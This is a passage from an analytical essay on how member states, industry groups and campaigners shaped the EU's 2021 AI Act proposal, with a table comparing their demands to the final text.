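But anyone who wanted ethics to be both a legal duty and a selling point faced a problem, because a company can't stand out by doing what the law requires of all its competitors. A German start-up that protects its customers by choice may win business from a careless American rival. Once the law makes the rival do the same, the start-up loses that advantage, at least inside the EU.

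By 2025 the promised advantage had not arrived, and Castro was right that ethics would not make up for an inferior product. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasted the billions that the United States and China were investing with Europe's focus on ethics and regulation. It recommended that the EU add an "aggressive industrial policy", but not that it give up strict standards.

### The paper from 14 governments

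On 8 October 2020 Politico reported that 14 member states had asked the Commission not to over-regulate AI. AI-Regulation.com summarised the story without naming its writer, so this story, too, can be attributed only to Politico and not to Delcker.

Denmark led the group. The other signatories were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Together, the 14 countries made up just over half of the 27 member states. The idea dated from at least June, when a smaller group of countries promised, in D9+'s *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020), to seek a joint position.

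In *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, ministers from Denmark and 13 other EU member states welcomed the Commission's plan and accepted legislation for risks that existing law did not cover, although the headline might suggest that they opposed a law. They wanted common rules partly because differing national rules would make it harder for companies to expand across the EU.

Their main condition was that high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule". They thought that judging risk only by sector and application, as in the white paper, would classify too much AI as high-risk and go out of date. They wanted an objective method that accounted for both the severity and likelihood of harm.

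For everything else they proposed soft law, including self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label. They argued that the technology was changing fast and that governments could learn from voluntary schemes before setting rules. A label would also show buyers which products to trust, giving European companies a "first-mover advantage". A voluntary label avoids the problem with ethics as a selling point, because companies that earn it still stand out from those that don't.

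Labels work best when the person at risk is also the customer. The Danish Government, in its own comments on the white paper, cited a 2019 study in which 65% of citizens said a label would influence their choice, and over 80% said they would avoid shops they suspected of handling their data irresponsibly. Even if people do as they say, these answers concern choices they make as shoppers. A job applicant does not choose the software that ranks her application, and the employer who does may care more about speed than about fairness to her.

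Those Danish comments were friendlier to the white paper than the joint paper was. Denmark called the two-part test for high-risk AI "a good starting point", though it wanted few sectors on the list and a risk assessment built in. It accepted binding requirements on training data, records and human oversight, and said that a doctor must have the final say when AI helps with a diagnosis. It did not want small companies exempted from conformity assessment, because their customers would demand a certificate anyway. It was worried about the category of uses that would be high-risk in every sector, and wanted a short and complete list if the Commission insisted on having one.

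Within three weeks of Politico's story, the Commission had dropped the two-part test. The 14 governments may have contributed to that decision, but for stand-alone systems the Commission replaced the test with a list of uses that counted as high-risk in any sector, an approach Denmark had been wary of.

Germany did not sign, and had called for tighter rules. It held the presidency of the Council of the EU then, so it chaired the ministers' meetings. Justicia's *EU nations call for 'soft law solutions' in future Artificial Intelligence regulation*, a summary published the day after Politico's story, warned that the 14 countries' approach could conflict with Germany's, but gave no details. Germany also believed that ethics would help sell AI. According to ECFR, its government saw "ethical and legal requirements" as a future trademark of AI made in Germany.

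The division did not last. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* lists Germany alongside France, Sweden and Denmark among the countries that have since pushed to weaken EU technology laws.

### The case from industry

Large American companies argued that little new law was needed. Google said in 2019 that existing rules and self-regulation would be enough "in the vast majority of instances", and later criticised measures in the white paper as harmful to the sector. Microsoft also wanted the EU to rely on existing law as far as possible. Its one concession, reported in Science|Business' *EU struggles to go from talk to action on artificial intelligence* (2020), was that the law should require developers to disclose the limits and risks of their systems if they did not do so voluntarily, at least for high-risk uses.

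The German AI association KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 250 mostly young companies, went further and called a general AI law unworkable. In its nine-point plan, *Neun-Punkte-Plan zur Regulierung der KI in der EU* (2021), published a month before the proposal, it argued that AI had no clear legal definition and that authorities would have to read every program's code to find out whether the law applied. It wanted the EU to update existing rules for cars, aircraft and healthcare, and to write new ones only for high-risk uses that those rules did not cover.

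The objection about definitions is good, but the point about reading code is exaggerated. If the law covers only certain uses, an inspector can start by checking what the software is used for. Software that ranks job applicants is easy to recognise from what it does, and the inspector needs to ask how it works only after that.

The association also asked that the law never hold a machine to a higher standard than a person doing the same job. It gave the example of driving, where it blamed human error for about 94% of serious accidents. A car that crashes half as often as people do would save many lives, so a law that kept it off the road for being imperfect would be a bad law. The principle works less well for recruitment, because a prejudiced program can reject the same people at every company that buys it, while a prejudiced manager harms only the applicants that manager sees.

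The association based its argument about cost on research into the GDPR. The research suggested that Google and Facebook had gained market share after the GDPR took effect, because large companies could handle the work of complying more easily than small ones. The association feared that an AI law would have the same effect. But its members also complained that the lack of clear rules made it hard to raise money, so they had something to gain from a law.

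Commission officials later estimated, in the memorandum accompanying the proposal, that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance. Together, these costs come to at most about 8.5% of the system's value. But an average is a poor guide to the costs of a start-up with one product and few customers, which was the association's concern.

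### The case from campaigners

Campaigners made their own case for ethics as an advantage. In *Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2018), the digital rights group Access Now said the rule of law could put the EU ahead, and compared good AI rules with the safety standards that became a mark of quality for European cars. It also warned against "knee-jerk lawmaking".

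It was concerned about software that was already helping to decide on loans, job applications and bail. It asked whether each person should have to challenge an unfair algorithm alone or whether regulators should act for everyone affected. It also asked whether some decisions were too important to leave to a machine at all. A risk-based method can answer that last question only if it includes a category of forbidden uses.

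The white paper had no such category, which was one of AlgorithmWatch's main complaints. AlgorithmWatch accused the Commission of sharing industry's view of AI, quoting consultancies such as McKinsey at length and treating regulation mainly as a way to make consumers trust the technology. If the aim is trust, a harmful system that nobody notices is not much of a problem. AlgorithmWatch also criticised the Commission for ignoring automated weapons, saying little of substance about data centres' energy use, and overlooking how AI can give more power to those who already have it.

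European Digital Rights (EDRi) and about 60 other groups sent the Commission a list of "red lines" in January 2021. The list included biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring, and AI used in border control or to assess the risk posed by criminal defendants.

### Which demands reached the proposal

The table leaves out the dispute over facial recognition.

| Demand | Made by | In the April 2021 proposal? |
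|---|---|---|
| Binding requirements mainly for high-risk AI | Denmark and 13 other EU member states; KI Bundesverband | Yes |
| Judge risk by likelihood and severity | Denmark and 13 other EU member states | Yes, as criteria for adding uses to the list |
| Voluntary European label | Denmark and 13 other EU member states | No, only voluntary codes of conduct |
| Keep statistical models out of the definition of AI | Danish Government | No, the definition named statistical approaches |
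| No general AI law | KI Bundesverband | No |
| Regulate AI in cars and aircraft through existing laws | KI Bundesverband | Yes |
| Human performance as the standard for accuracy | KI Bundesverband | No |
| Duty to disclose a system's limits | Microsoft | Yes, for high-risk AI |
| Ban on social scoring | EDRi and others | Partly, for public authorities only |
| Bans on predictive policing and on AI in border control | EDRi and others | No, mostly high-risk instead |
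| Action on the energy AI uses | AlgorithmWatch | No, only as an option in voluntary codes |

Access Now had asked who should challenge an unfair system. Under the Commission's proposal, regulators would enforce the law, and the people affected would get no new right to complain.

### Lobbying, markets or rights?

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, blamed lobbying for the slow and cautious start. He belonged to the 52-member expert group that wrote the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. By his count, 26 of the members directly represented industry and only four were ethicists. He told Science|Business that industrial lobbying had "contaminated" the whole process and that talk of ethics was delaying regulation. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission had chosen the members through an open call.

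Metzinger's account fits the voluntary guidelines better than it fits the proposal. If industry had been in control, the EU would probably not have proposed a general AI law with large fines. Companies did get much of what they wanted on scope and self-assessment, but so did the 14 governments, which had also asked for a narrow law. The proposal alone is not enough to tell whether the Commission was granting the companies' request or the governments', or whether officials would have kept the law narrow anyway. Metzinger was more accurate about delay. In July 2020 he passed on a legal expert's guess that a law would take around nine years to become enforceable. The bans took less than five, but the main high-risk rules will have taken more than seven if they apply in December 2027 as planned.

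Concern for the single market explains more of what the EU wanted from the law. Niklas and Dencik, in *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, trace EU technology policy back to the 1970s and 1980s, when officials already worried about falling behind the United States and Japan. They find that the aim of building a common market shaped even laws that now look like protections for rights, including early data protection rules. In 2018, three years before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission was calling for legal solutions to stop the market for AI from fragmenting. The rivals have changed since, and Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti, in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, place AI regulation in the context of a return to great power politics.

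The design of the law supports this explanation better than its legal basis does. Makers of high-risk AI would check it against common requirements, put a CE mark on it and sell it in every member state, much as makers of toys and lifts do. The Commission also relied mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, but this is weaker evidence. The EU has no general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights, so officials who cared only about rights would probably have used the same legal basis.

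But market-building cannot explain which uses the Commission chose. A company selling CV software would have been happy with no rules, as long as no country had any. Recruitment, credit and policing are on the list because mistakes there harm people's rights. The clearest example is the ban on police use of live facial recognition, which closed part of a market and went against the wishes of governments that wanted to use the technology.
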